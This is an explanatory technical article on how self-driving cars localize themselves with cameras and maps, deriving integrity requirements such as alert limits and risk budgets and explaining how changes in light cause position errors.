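# Safety assurance of camera-based localization for self-driving cars under sparse maps and changing light

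## How a car finds its position with a camera and a map

Localization means estimating a car's position and orientation relative to a map. Together these are called the pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three angles for orientation. With an accurate pose estimate, the car can use the map to locate things its sensors do not yet show, such as a lane that ends beyond the next bend or a stop line behind a truck. If the estimate is wrong, the car misplaces everything it takes from the map.

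Satellite navigation (GNSS, such as GPS and Galileo) gives a position almost anywhere, but tall buildings block and reflect its signals. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022) point out in *Integrity of Visual Navigation* that cameras do well in those streets because dense urban surroundings offer plenty to recognize, and that many vehicles already carry cameras for other tasks. Safety assurance means showing how large the error of a camera-based position can get, and engineers have no settled method for doing this. It is harder when the map is sparse, with few landmarks per stretch of road, and when the light differs from the light at the time of mapping.

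### From the image to matched landmarks

A landmark is a mapped feature, such as a corner point, pole, sign or lane line, that the car can recognize and measure its position against. In the most accurate systems, the map is a cloud of 3D points reconstructed from many photographs, with a numerical description stored for each point.

A car needs a rough starting position before it matches a front-camera image to the map, because comparing the image with every point in a city would be slow and would produce many false matches. It usually gets this position from GNSS or from its own estimate a moment earlier. If it has neither, it can search the map for images that look similar. Sarlin, Cadena and colleagues (2018), in *From Coarse to Fine*, condensed the whole image into a single vector, retrieved the most similar images from the map's database, and grouped those that showed the same part of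 the scene. They then matched the image in detail against one place at a time, stopping at the first valid pose. *ReACE* (2026) reports that pipelines of this kind still reach state-of-the-art accuracy, but that their maps take hours to build and gigabytes to store, which is one reason to want a sparser map.

The software next extracts features from the new image. A feature is a distinctive point, typically a corner, together with a descriptor, which is a list of numbers that summarizes the patch around the point. The software compares these descriptors with those of nearby landmarks and pairs the most similar ones. Each pair, called a match, is a hypothesis that the pixel shows that landmark.

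Some newer systems do not store a point cloud. *ImLoc* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores ordinary photographs, each with a depth map that gives the distance to what its pixels show. It matches points across the whole image instead of only at selected corners, then uses the depth map to turn each match into a 3D point. It placed 97.9% of daytime images from five sites in Oxford within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees of their true position and orientation. About 1% were off by more than one metre or 10 degrees.

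Wrong matches are hard to avoid because the windows of an office block look alike, a van can hide the sign behind it, and a car that was parked on the street on mapping day may have since driven off. A wrong match is a fault, meaning an error that the normal noise model doesn't cover. It can be off by any amount, while ordinary noise shifts a feature by only a pixel or so.

### From matches to a pose

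The link between pose and pixels is the pinhole projection, which treats the lens as a single point through which all light passes:

$$u=\left(f\,\frac{X}{Z}+\frac{N_w}{2},\;\; f\,\frac{Y}{Z}+\frac{N_h}{2}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the pixel position of the landmark, column first and row second. The landmark's coordinates relative to the camera are $X$ to the right, $Y$ downwards and $Z$ straight ahead. The focal length $f$, in pixels, sets the magnification. The image is $N_w$ pixels wide and $N_h$ pixels high, and a point straight ahead lands in the middle. The map gives landmarks in world coordinates $X^{W}$, which the pose converts to camera coordinates by $(X,Y,Z)=R\,(X^{W}-c)$, where $c$ is the camera's position and $R$ is the rotation that describes its orientation.

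With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a signpost 20 metres ahead of the camera and 2 metres to the right appears 100 pixels right of the image centre. Moving the car 20 centimetres to the right shifts the post by 10 pixels in the image. Turning the car by about 0.6 degrees shifts it by roughly the same amount, so one post is not enough to distinguish a sideways move from a turn. Adding a second post 100 metres away makes it possible to distinguish them, because the sideways move shifts that post by only 2 pixels, while the turn shifts it by about 10.

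Finding the camera's pose from $n$ matched landmarks is the perspective-n-point problem, which Fischler and Bolles named in *Random Sample Consensus* (1981). They proved that three landmarks leave at most four possible poses, and further matches determine which is right. The same paper introduced RANSAC, the usual defence against wrong matches. *A Guide to Structureless Visual Localization* (2025) still describes a three-point solver inside a RANSAC loop as the typical arrangement for calibrated cameras.

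RANSAC draws three matches at random and computes the poses that fit them. From each pose, it projects all the other landmarks into the image and counts how many land close enough to their features. After many draws, it keeps the pose that fits the most matches and discards the matches that don't fit. An older method fits all the matches, deletes the worst one and fits again. Fischler and Bolles tried both on 20 landmarks with five gross errors. The older method stopped with three of the five errors still in its solution, while RANSAC found the right answer on its second draw.

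How many draws are enough depends on the share $w$ of correct matches. To have probability $z$ of drawing at least one triple without a wrong match takes

$$k=\frac{\log(1-z)}{\log(1-w^{3})}$$

draws. For $z$ = 99%, that is 35 draws if half the matches are correct and 574 if only a fifth are. The 99% covers the luck of the draw and nothing else. It is not the probability that the winning pose is right, because wrong matches can also agree with one another.

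With the surviving matches, the computer refines the pose by weighted least squares:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_{x}\;\big(\mu-\pi(x)\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_n^{-1}\,\big(\mu-\pi(x)\big)$$

The estimate $\hat{x}$ is the candidate pose $x$ that makes the expression smallest. The vector $\mu$ stacks the measured pixel positions of all matched features, and $\pi(x)$ stacks the positions where the pinhole projection would put their landmarks if the camera had pose $x$. The differences between the two are the residuals. The transpose sign $\top$ turns the column of residuals into a row so that the product is a single number. $\Sigma_n$ is the covariance matrix of the pixel noise, and its inverse weights the residuals so that a corner with a noise of half a pixel counts sixteen times as much as one with a noise of two pixels.

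The formula assumes correct matches and noise that averages out, but imperfect camera calibration adds a constant bias to each measurement that does not average out. The projection is also strongly nonlinear, so the solver has to start from a guess and improve it step by step. Zhu and colleagues simulated a camera that saw five points with no noise and no wrong matches, and the solver still settled on a wrong pose when it started from a poor guess. Such a false solution can leave residuals almost as small as those of the true one, in which case a close fit is not evidence that the position is accurate.

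### Smoothing over time, and odometry without a map

Each image gives one pose, with some random error. If poses arrive ten times a second, a truck at 120 km/h travels more than three metres between them, so motion sensors track its movement between poses. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck that does this, although it matches laser scans (lidar) to the map instead of camera images. The system predicts position, speed and orientation 100 times a second using an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Ten times a second, map matching provides a pose and an estimate of its uncertainty. A Kalman filter combines this pose with the prediction, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The same kind of filter can use camera poses.

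The prediction is the starting position for the next match. In the truck, the matcher searches only candidate poses close to the prediction. This saves time, but if the prediction is badly wrong, the true pose falls outside the search. Production cars have less information to work with. In *B²F-Map* (2026), the car matches the lane markings in its camera image to a simple lane map, generated from an ordinary street map plus the number and width of the lanes. It then solves for its poses jointly from those matches, GNSS and inertial data.

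A car can track its own movement without a map. Dead reckoning uses only wheel and inertial sensors. Visual odometry matches features between successive camera images and computes how the camera moved. With a single camera, it recovers the direction of travel but not the distance, which has to come from another sensor. Each pose estimate builds on the previous one, so small errors accumulate into drift. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) notes that this happens especially where surfaces are plain or repetitive.

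The drift is small relative to the distance travelled. *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026), a two-camera system, drifted by less than 1% of that distance on nine of the eleven test drives in KITTI, a standard driving dataset; one of the two exceptions was a highway with little texture. But 1% of 500 metres is five metres, more than the width of a lane. Caballero, Garcia-Fidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Odometer-Agnostic Drift Correction Using OpenStreetMap Lane Geometry*, measured a mean horizontal error of 5.34 metres for the visual system ORB-SLAM3 on KITTI and 22.90 metres on the longer drives of KITTI-360. Fitting the recent path to lane centrelines from a free street map cut these errors to 3.32 and 12.21 metres. Even a crude map therefore reduces drift, but not enough for the car to tell which lane it is in.

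When a car matches camera images against a map, its position error does not grow with distance, because each good match corrects the estimate against the map's fixed coordinates. But the error can jump if the system accepts a set of wrong matches.

### When the car may use its position

Accuracy figures describe typical performance, whereas integrity is the trust that a user can place in a position, including timely warning when the position is unfit for use. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, civil aviation tends to state accuracy as the error that 95% of positions stay below, while integrity requirements range from 99.999% to 99.9999999%. The 1% of Oxford images with large position errors barely affect an accuracy score. Those errors are central to integrity, although a filter with motion sensors would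 catch some of them.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The alert limit is the largest position error at which driving still counts as safe, and it has to be smaller than that margin because the car also makes steering errors. Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, cite a sideways alert limit of 0.72 metres for a mid-size vehicle on a freeway.

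While driving, the car does not know its true position, so it cannot compare its error with this alert limit. Instead, it computes a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed with no more than a stated, very small probability. The car may use the position if the protection level is 0.45 metres, but at 1.10 metres the system must raise an alert, even if the actual error is tiny. Availability is the share of time that the protection level stays below the alert limit.

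The dangerous case is a protection level of 0.45 metres and a true error of 0.90. The car is then partly outside its lane while its own figures show nothing amiss. This is hazardous misleading information, and integrity risk is the probability that it occurs. Zhu and colleagues write the requirement as

$$P\big(\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert>AL\ \text{ and }\ PL\le AL\big)\le IR_{\max}$$

where $\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert$ is the distance between the estimated and the true position, $AL$ the alert limit, $PL$ the protection level and $IR_{\max}$ the largest tolerable risk. The time to alert adds a deadline: the longest permissible delay between the moment the error goes out of tolerance and the warning. With a time to alert of one second, a car at 120 km/h could travel 33 metres on a bad position before the alert was late.

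Sources differ on what counts as "hazardously misleading". A National Academies text on WAAS, the American system that sends GPS corrections to aircraft, applies the term to any error above the protection level. Navipedia calls an error that exceeds the protection level but not the alert limit only "misleading". The lane example follows Navipedia's convention, as do Zhu and colleagues.

Engineers check these properties on a Stanford diagram, which is named after the university. *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics*, from the Stanford WADGPS Lab, used it for aircraft in the 1990s. The horizontal axis shows the true error, the vertical axis shows the protection level, and each moment of a test adds one point. The two values are equal along the diagonal. Two other lines mark the alert limit, one on each axis. The regions for a car in its lane, with an alert limit of 0.72 metres, are as follows.

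| True error | Protection level | Place on the diagram | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.45 m | Above the diagonal, below the alert-limit line | Normal operation |
| 0.60 m | 0.45 m | Below the diagonal, error within the alert limit | Misleading information |
| 0.90 m | 0.45 m | Below the diagonal, error beyond the alert limit | Hazardous misleading information |
| 0.20 m | 1.10 m | Above the alert-limit line | Unavailable, though the position was good |
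| 0.90 m | 1.10 m | Above the alert-limit line | Unavailable, and rightly so |

The diagram requires the true error, so it is used in testing, where a more precise reference system can supply it. Even then, a diagram with no failures can make a system look safer than it is. In *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006) describe a day on which a satellite test system in the Canary Islands produced no misleading information with all satellites in use. When they recomputed the position for every possible subset of satellites, a huge number of subsets failed, because good satellites had been masking bad ones. Plentiful landmarks could presumably mask bad matches in the same way, leaving the problem hidden until the car reaches a road with few mapped landmarks.

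### Robustness is not integrity

Most computer vision work has aimed for robustness, which means recovering from errors and continuing to deliver positions under difficult conditions. A system with integrity quantifies the risk that its position is wrong and gives a warning instead of a best guess when that risk is too high. Robustness and integrity are easy to confuse because they share tools, such as statistical tests and outlier rejection.

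Zhu and colleagues draw the contrast with ORB-SLAM, a widely used open-source program that builds a map and tracks the camera within it at the same time. When it starts up, it fits two geometric models to the scene and continues with the one that scores higher, without computing the probability that this choice is wrong. Its successor, ORB-SLAM3, can find its place again in an earlier map after it loses track. This improves continuity, but the program does not estimate the risk of resuming in the wrong place. That may be a sensible trade-off for a drone filming a building, but in a car, resuming with a confident position in the neighbouring lane is worse than reporting that the position is lost.

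Adding a safeguard does not always make localization safer. Zhu and colleagues give the example of data in which 60% of the measurements share the same large bias, so a filter that discards the minority discards the good measurements. RANSAC has the same weakness because it also favours the largest group of measurements that agree. A row of identical lamp posts, each matched to its neighbour, could produce a large group that agrees on the wrong position. Zhu and colleagues add that the risks of RANSAC's random sampling have been little studied. They would accept a somewhat less accurate algorithm if its structure let engineers quantify the error at each step, so the algorithm that performs best on a benchmark may not be the right choice for a car.

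## How much position error a self-driving car can tolerate

A localization requirement consists of an alert limit and a permitted integrity risk. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford, 2019) derives the permitted risk from road deaths and the alert limit from the size of cars and lanes. The requirement applies to the whole localization system, whatever sensors it uses.

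### From road deaths to a failure rate

In 2016, 37,461 people died in 34,439 fatal crashes on US roads, or 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles. US commercial aviation averaged 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile between 2010 and 2015, and Reid and colleagues took that rate as the goal for automated cars. By their figures, reaching it would be close to a fiftyfold improvement, though they call it hundredfold. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, over more than 100 million driverless miles. Because that figure covers injuries and not deaths, it doesn't show how close Waymo's cars are to the goal.

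Dividing the aviation figure by 1.09 deaths per fatal crash, and rounding down, gives a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, or one in five billion miles. Most failures kill nobody. About one in 172 crashes in US police records is fatal, but Reid and colleagues assumed one fatal crash per hundred failures, which makes the requirement stricter. The target then limits the failure rates of the car's two main parts:

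$$2\times10^{-10}=10^{-2}\,\big(P_{veh}+P_{vds}\big)$$

Here $P_{veh}$ is the failure rate per mile of the vehicle's mechanical and electrical systems, and $P_{vds}$ is that of the "virtual driver" (the sensors and software that replace the human). Splitting the budget equally allows each of them 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. Crash records suggest that vehicle systems are already near this rate, at about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸.

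Localization receives a tenth of the virtual driver's share, 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, because its errors pass through path planning into steering and braking. A failure here means hazardous misleading information. The one-tenth share is a design choice, which Reid and colleagues call one possible allocation.

The rate per hour depends on speed. At 10 mph, roughly the lowest speed at which airbags deploy, 10⁻⁹ per mile equals 10⁻⁸ per hour. At 85 mph, the highest US speed limit, it equals 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reid and colleagues chose the stricter value, 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous driving. This also matches the top integrity level of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. They trust their crash ratio only to within a factor of ten, so the result is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

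### From lane width to an alert limit

The geometry starts with a rectangle around the car, large enough to contain it wherever it might be, given the permitted position error. The rectangle's length $y$ is the car's length plus twice the longitudinal limit, and its width $x$ is the car's width plus twice the lateral limit. The whole rectangle has to fit inside the lane. On a bend, its inner side touches the inner edge of the lane while its outer corners touch the outer edge. With lane width $w$ and curve radius $r$, Pythagoras gives the greatest possible width:

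$$x=\sqrt{\left(r+\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2-\left(\tfrac{y}{2}\right)^2}+\tfrac{w}{2}-r$$

For a freeway, Reid and colleagues used a 3.6-metre lane, a curve radius of 150 metres and a car at the upper end of passenger size, 2.1 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. They set the longitudinal limit at 1.5 metres, which is tight enough to find an exit ramp. The rectangle is then 8.8 metres long, and

$$x=\sqrt{151.8^2-4.4^2}+1.8-150\approx3.54\ \text{m}$$

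Subtracting the car's width from the available width in the lane and halving the result gives a lateral limit of 0.72 metres on a freeway bend. The limit on a straight road would be 0.75 metres, so the bend makes little difference.

Curvature matters more on local streets, where Reid and colleagues use the example of a 3-metre lane with a radius of 20 metres. A car making a right-angle turn needs to know its position equally well in both directions, so they set the lateral and longitudinal limits equal, and the formula gives 0.33 metres for both. On a straight street of the same width, the lateral limit would be 0.45 metres. They left out the 2.7-metre lanes of some quiet residential streets as too restrictive. With the same bend, such a lane would reduce the limits for the largest cars to about 0.19 metres.

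The limit on height error is 1.47 metres, a third of the minimum clearance between road decks, so that the car can determine which level of an interchange it is on.

### Heading error and everyday accuracy

A car that misjudges its heading also misjudges where its corners are. With a heading error of 1.5 degrees, the front bumper of the 5.8-metre car is about 8 centimetres to the side of where the software places it. Angular errors also turn part of the longitudinal and vertical error into lateral error. If the permitted angular error $\delta_\lambda$, in radians, is the same about all three axes, the condition is

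$$\delta_{lat}+\left(\delta_{lon}+\delta_{vert}+\tfrac{l}{2}\right)\delta_\lambda\le AL_{lat}$$

where $\delta_{lat}$, $\delta_{lon}$ and $\delta_{vert}$ are the permitted lateral, longitudinal and vertical errors, $l$ is the car's length and $AL_{lat}$ is the lateral limit from the lane geometry. On the freeway, Reid and colleagues allow 1.5 degrees (0.026 radians), 1.40 metres longitudinally and 1.30 metres vertically. The angular term comes to 0.15 metres, which reduces the lateral limit from 0.72 to 0.57. On local streets they allow only 0.5 degrees, which costs 0.04 metres and leaves 0.29.

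To turn these limits into everyday accuracy, they assumed that errors follow a normal distribution. An error that occurs with a probability of 10⁻⁸ then lies 5.73 standard deviations from zero, whereas 95% of errors lie within 1.96. The 95% accuracy therefore has to be 2.92 times smaller than the limit, which gives 0.20 metres on freeways and 0.10 on local streets. Smaller cars have more room:

| Vehicle | Freeway: lateral limit from geometry | After heading error | 95% accuracy | Local street: lateral limit from geometry | After heading error | 95% accuracy |
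|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-size car | 0.85 m | 0.72 m | 0.24 m | 0.48 m | 0.44 m | 0.15 m |
| Full-size car | 0.80 m | 0.66 m | 0.23 m | 0.42 m | 0.38 m | 0.13 m |
| Standard pickup | 0.76 m | 0.62 m | 0.21 m | 0.38 m | 0.34 m | 0.12 m |
| Largest passenger vehicle | 0.72 m | 0.57 m | 0.20 m | 0.33 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Six-wheel pickup | 0.56 m | 0.40 m | 0.14 m | – | – | – |

The position error limit is 0.72 metres both for the largest vehicles before heading error is taken into account and for a mid-size car after it is.

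Meeting the 95% figures is necessary but not sufficient. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not be normally distributed, and camera errors clearly are not. The image-matching system *ImLoc* makes large errors in about 1% of its Oxford images, and these would practically never occur if its errors were normally distributed. A camera system can therefore meet the accuracy requirement but miss the integrity requirement by several orders of magnitude.

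The formulas also leave out steering error and allot the whole gap between the car and the lane edge to localization error. If the car strays 20 centimetres from the lane centre, that gap shrinks from 0.57 metres to 0.37. However, a car that crosses a lane line does not necessarily hit anything, and the allowance of one fatal crash per hundred failures accounts for this only roughly.

Because the car keeps moving between position updates, Reid and colleagues recommend about 200 updates a second on freeways. At that rate, the car travels roughly a tenth of the longitudinal error limit between updates.

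### Aircraft, trains and looser figures for cars

Cars have an unusually tight alert limit, although their permitted risk is not unusual. Reid and colleagues quote a risk of 10⁻⁹ per 150 seconds for an aircraft landing on instruments in the worst visibility, which is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and close to their figure for cars. The aircraft has to meet it only during the landing, and its vertical limit is 5 metres. Trains have a stricter rate, 10⁻⁹ per hour, with a limit of 20 metres along the track and 2.5 metres for telling parallel tracks apart. The rails keep the train in place sideways, so in that direction its navigation system only has to identify which track it is on. A car has no rails to keep it in its lane, and the next lane may begin less than a metre from its side.

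Zhu and colleagues list much looser values for autonomous driving, with an integrity risk of 10⁻⁶ and an alert limit of 2.5 metres. They give these as order-of-magnitude examples, without deriving them or stating a time unit for the risk. A 2.5-metre error is enough to move a car from the middle of its lane into the next one, so a position estimate that only meets this limit can at best confirm which road the car is on.

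They credit their table to aviation standards and to reports from the EU's satellite navigation agency, but the agency's own figures for automated driving are different. Its *Report on Road User Needs and Requirements*, published under its earlier name, GSA, specifies an accuracy of 20 centimetres and a protection level of 10 to 15 metres at a risk of 10⁻⁷. If errors were normally distributed, an accuracy of 20 centimetres at 95% would correspond to a bound of about 0.54 metres at that risk, so the two figures are consistent only if rare errors are far larger than a normal distribution would produce. A protection level of 10 metres may be realistic for satellite positioning among tall buildings, but it is too large to ensure that a car stays in its lane.

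The agency, now called EUSPA, moved closer to Ford's figures after consulting users in December 2020. Its *2020 Updates to the Road & Automotive User Needs and Requirements Report* lists requirements of horizontal accuracy better than 20 centimetres and an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. The agreement is encouraging, but the figures came from a discussion forum and do not independently confirm the derivation.

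### When a driver supervises

Many cars on sale steer themselves while a driver watches the road. In *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Reid, Neish and Manning of Xona Space Systems, a satellite navigation company, derived localization requirements for these cars. They took their model from aviation, where safety calculations assume that the pilot catches no faults in a fully automatic landing and three in four in an approach where the pilot decides at a height of 60 metres whether to land.

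Research on drivers taking over from automation suggests that they fail about 37% of the time, so Reid, Neish and Manning assumed that a driver misses 40% of faults. They allowed the driving system to fail as often as human drivers do today, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile. Because the driver would catch the other 60% of faults, fatal crashes would fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, or 40% of today's rate. They again allotted localization a tenth of the system's allowed failure rate, or roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour.

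That is a hundred times looser than the requirement for driverless cars, mostly because the target is a modest improvement on human driving instead of the safety of air travel. The driver accounts for little of the difference. Under the original target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, a driver who misses 40% of faults would let the system fail only 2.5 times as often.

The limit also depends on what the position is used for. An assistance feature that works only on freeways has to identify the road, and a lane-change feature has to identify the lane. The limits below are for lateral error.

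| What the car must know | Freeway, from geometry | After heading error | Localization's share | Localization's share on local streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which road | 3.57 m | 3.19 m | 2.26 m | 1.93 m |
| Which lane | 1.77 m | 1.57 m | 1.11 m | 0.89 m |
| Where in the lane | 0.72 m | 0.58 m | 0.41 m | 0.21 m |

A supervised car that keeps its lane has a tighter limit (0.41 metres) than a driverless one (0.57 metres) because its limit leaves room for errors in the map. The driverless limit, from 2019, applied only to the car's position relative to the map. For the supervised car, Reid, Neish and Manning also allowed for errors in the map's own coordinates. They split the total allowance equally between positioning and map errors so that ordinary fleet cars could collect the map data. Because independent errors add as squares, each share is the total divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

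For a car that matches camera images to mapped landmarks, the looser 2019 limit is often more relevant. If the whole map is shifted by 30 centimetres, its landmarks and lanes shift together, and the car still finds the middle of the lane. A satellite position does not shift with the map, so it needs the tighter limit. The camera-based car loses this advantage if the map's lanes are misplaced relative to its landmarks.

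### Does the car need a precise map position?

The Ford derivation assumes that every localization failure leads directly to a planning failure. This is reasonable if the car follows a path defined on its map, but some developers' cars steer mainly by what their sensors detect at that moment. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network can still take a map as input, but some of Waymo's rivals consider high-definition maps, which show lanes to within centimetres or decimetres, unnecessary.

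Wayve is the clearest proponent of this view. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *The UK's autonomous revolution*, the company believes that driving without such maps will let it expand faster and more cheaply than competitors confined to mapped areas. It planned a driverless service with Uber in London for 2026.

Waymo defends detailed maps but does not treat them as the final authority. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", an input that supplements the sensors and helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Vehicle platforms still require confidence and integrity information along with the position itself, according to *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (Säger, Mänz and Halft, 2026), a consultancy study for the European Space Agency.

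A car that steers by the painted lane lines still has to know its position in the lane to within about half a metre, but it measures that position from the lines. Much of the requirement therefore moves from localization to lane detection, along with the work of proving that the car meets it. The dangerous fault is then, for example, mistaking an old lane line at roadworks for the new one beside it, rather than matching the wrong landmark. The map position only has to identify the correct lane, which on a freeway limits its error to 1.57 metres before any allowance for error in the map itself.

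The case for precision rests on things the camera cannot see. Bansal (2026), in *There's no such thing as mapless automated driving*, writing for the map company TomTom, lists lane choice, speed limits, the shape of junctions and whatever lies beyond camera range. TomTom sells such maps, and Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo promotes favour its own head start. Still, the argument holds for some of these uses, and how much precision they need varies:

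- **Lane rules.** If queuing cars cover a turn arrow, the car has to take the rule from the map. An error of one lane width applies the rule to the wrong lane, so the car needs lane-level accuracy.
- **Stop lines.** Snow or wear can hide a stop line completely. The longitudinal error then carries over in full, and the 1.5 metres allowed on a freeway could put the car's nose in a pedestrian crossing. The local-street limit of 0.33 metres is about the width of a narrow stop line.
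- **Hidden junctions.** A car approaching a junction behind a bend mainly needs to slow down in time. At 50 km/h, an error of 3 metres changes the moment of braking by about 0.2 seconds, and the cameras can correct it once the junction comes into view.

A precise map position is therefore needed in fewer places than the Ford derivation implies, but in those places the cameras may not provide an independent check on it. When a network uses the map as a hint, its designers do not set the map's influence by hand, so they would have to measure how much steering error a wrong map position can cause. The Ford formulas have no term for this.

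Steering directly from camera images could also raise the permitted failure rate for localization, and the calculation is the same as for a supervising driver. If the camera system detected nine out of ten dangerous position errors, localization could fail ten times as often for the same overall risk. But this works only if the camera images are still clear when localization fails. If a car uses the same cameras for steering and localization, low sun can wash out the lane lines and the landmarks at the same time.

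## Why changes in light cause position errors

Camera-based localization calculates a car's position from the brightness of pixels. When the light changes, so do the pixel values, which makes some image features shift and others disappear. The software then matches fewer features to the map, or matches them incorrectly, and calculates the wrong pose. Some of these failures are easy to detect and others almost impossible, depending on which step the light disrupts.

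### Biases that repeat

A corner detector searches for points where brightness changes sharply in more than one direction. Its result therefore depends on how light falls on an object as well as on the object's shape. Zhu and colleagues write the measured position of feature $i$ as

$$\mu_i=\pi_i(x)+b_i+n_i$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ is the pixel position at which the landmark should appear from pose $x$, $n_i$ is random noise and $b_i$ is a bias. They introduce $b_i$ for calibration error, but they add that feature detection produces biases of its own, sometimes in more than half of the measurements.

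Their example is a photograph of a checkerboard that lies partly in shadow. About half of the detected corners were visibly out of place. Repeating the detection put them in almost the same wrong places, so the error was mostly bias. The error distribution also differed between a corner in deep shadow, one in good light and one beside an overexposed patch. A single noise figure for the whole image is therefore wrong. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee, 2020) makes the same criticism of programs that map and localize at once, which usually assume equal errors everywhere even though features in low-contrast areas have larger ones.

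Averaging over many features reduces random noise but not a bias they share. Suppose each feature has one pixel of noise and all features share a bias of three pixels. Over 100 features, the noise averages out to 0.1 pixels, while the bias is still three. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and landmarks 20 metres away, three pixels correspond to 6 centimetres of sideways movement or a turn of 0.17 degrees. Biases in different directions partly cancel across an image, but the remainder recurs in the next image if the light stays the same. A Kalman filter that treats successive errors as independent then computes a smaller uncertainty with every image, even though its position estimate is no more accurate.

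### Why comparing raw brightness fails first

Some programs skip features altogether. These direct methods look for the camera movement that makes the brightness of one image agree with that of another. They rely on brightness constancy, which *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019) expresses as

$$I(\mathbf{x},t)\approx I(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{u},\,t+\Delta t)$$

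Here $I$ is the brightness at pixel position $\mathbf{x}$ and time $t$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is how far the point moves in the image during the interval $\Delta t$. Direct methods have an advantage in scenes with little texture, according to *Challenges in Monocular Visual Odometry* (2017), because they can use much of the image. But any change in brightness counts as an error, even if every corner has not moved. Most feature descriptors depend on differences between neighbouring pixels, so they change little when the whole image becomes brighter.

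Images of a place can differ even when the scene itself has not changed. *How to Train a CAT* (2017) points out that cameras automatically adjust their gain and white balance, and that the brightness of a shiny surface depends on the viewing angle.

Raw brightness is almost useless for matching daytime and night images of the same place. In experiments from around 2012, Milford, Turner and Corke drove a mountain road at night and by day (*Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras*, 2025). They shrank the images to 64 by 48 pixels and compared each daytime image with all 740 night images. The correct night image ranked first in 0.55% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random guessing. Rescaling the brightness within small patches, and rescaling the match scores among neighbouring images, raised the figure to 5%.

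Adding features helps, but only if they can still be matched after the light changes. *Benchmarking Visual Feature Representations for LiDAR-Inertial-Visual Odometry Under Challenging Conditions* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares a direct method with four versions that first check its image points by feature matching. On robot data from a cave with changing light, the direct method had an error of 12.1 metres, even with lidar and inertial sensors. The best of the four versions reduced this to 0.49 metres, but one that used older, hand-designed features still had an error of 11.6 metres. Choi and colleagues attribute part of the error to abrupt changes of viewpoint. They also note that calibration can correct for a camera's own response to light, but not fully for a sunset, a light switch or a moving shadow. Zhu and colleagues leave direct methods out of their integrity framework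 because it is hard to verify that the light has stayed constant.

### What different kinds of light do

Darkness mainly reduces the number of features the software can detect. To get a bright enough image, a camera has to amplify its signal, which also amplifies the noise, or expose for longer, which causes blur. With low contrast and strong noise, many corners fall below the detector's threshold. This is mostly an availability problem, since the software can count the features and detect when there are too few.

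Motion blur displaces features as well as removing them. In a 10-millisecond exposure at 50 km/h, a car moves 14 centimetres, and a signpost 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right smears across less than one pixel. In 100 milliseconds, the signpost smears across about 7 pixels, and the corner of a building 10 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side smears across 80. To avoid blur when recording matching day and night images on a test track for *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drove at about 9 mph, which is too slow for normal traffic. At night they also cut the camera's rate from ten images a second to six to allow longer exposures.

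Zhao, Bellavia and colleagues (2026), in *SSMB*, measured the displacement on artificially blurred photographs. With SuperPoint and LightGlue, a widely used learned detector and matcher, 10% of matches under the heaviest blur were accurate to within 3 pixels and 61% to within 10 pixels. About half of the matches were therefore off by 3 to 10 pixels, which is enough to matter, since 10 pixels correspond to 20 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. Zhu and colleagues describe how blur can also produce a second set of corners, all displaced from the true ones in a similar direction. A pose that fits the displaced set is wrong but can leave small residuals.

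A long exposure also makes the estimated position lag behind the car, because the image is an average over the time the shutter was open. Milford and colleagues simulated this by averaging video frames. With a five-second exposure, the mean error was 32 metres, close to the distance the car travelled in 2.5 seconds. By the same reasoning, a 100-millisecond exposure at 50 km/h gives a position about 0.7 metres behind where the car is when the exposure ends, unless the software timestamps the image at the middle of the exposure. This error is about twice the 0.33-metre limit for local streets.

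Glare from a low sun drives pixels to their maximum value, which erases detail inside the saturated area and moves corners around its edge. Zhu and colleagues show this movement with a photograph of a tree against a bright sky. When they brightened the image, the detector still found corners at the top of the tree, but in different places, because the boundary of the saturated area now determined their positions. The corners looked much the same as before and shifted together, so the error barely showed in their descriptors and residuals. A simple check of the image's overall brightness would have detected the brightening.

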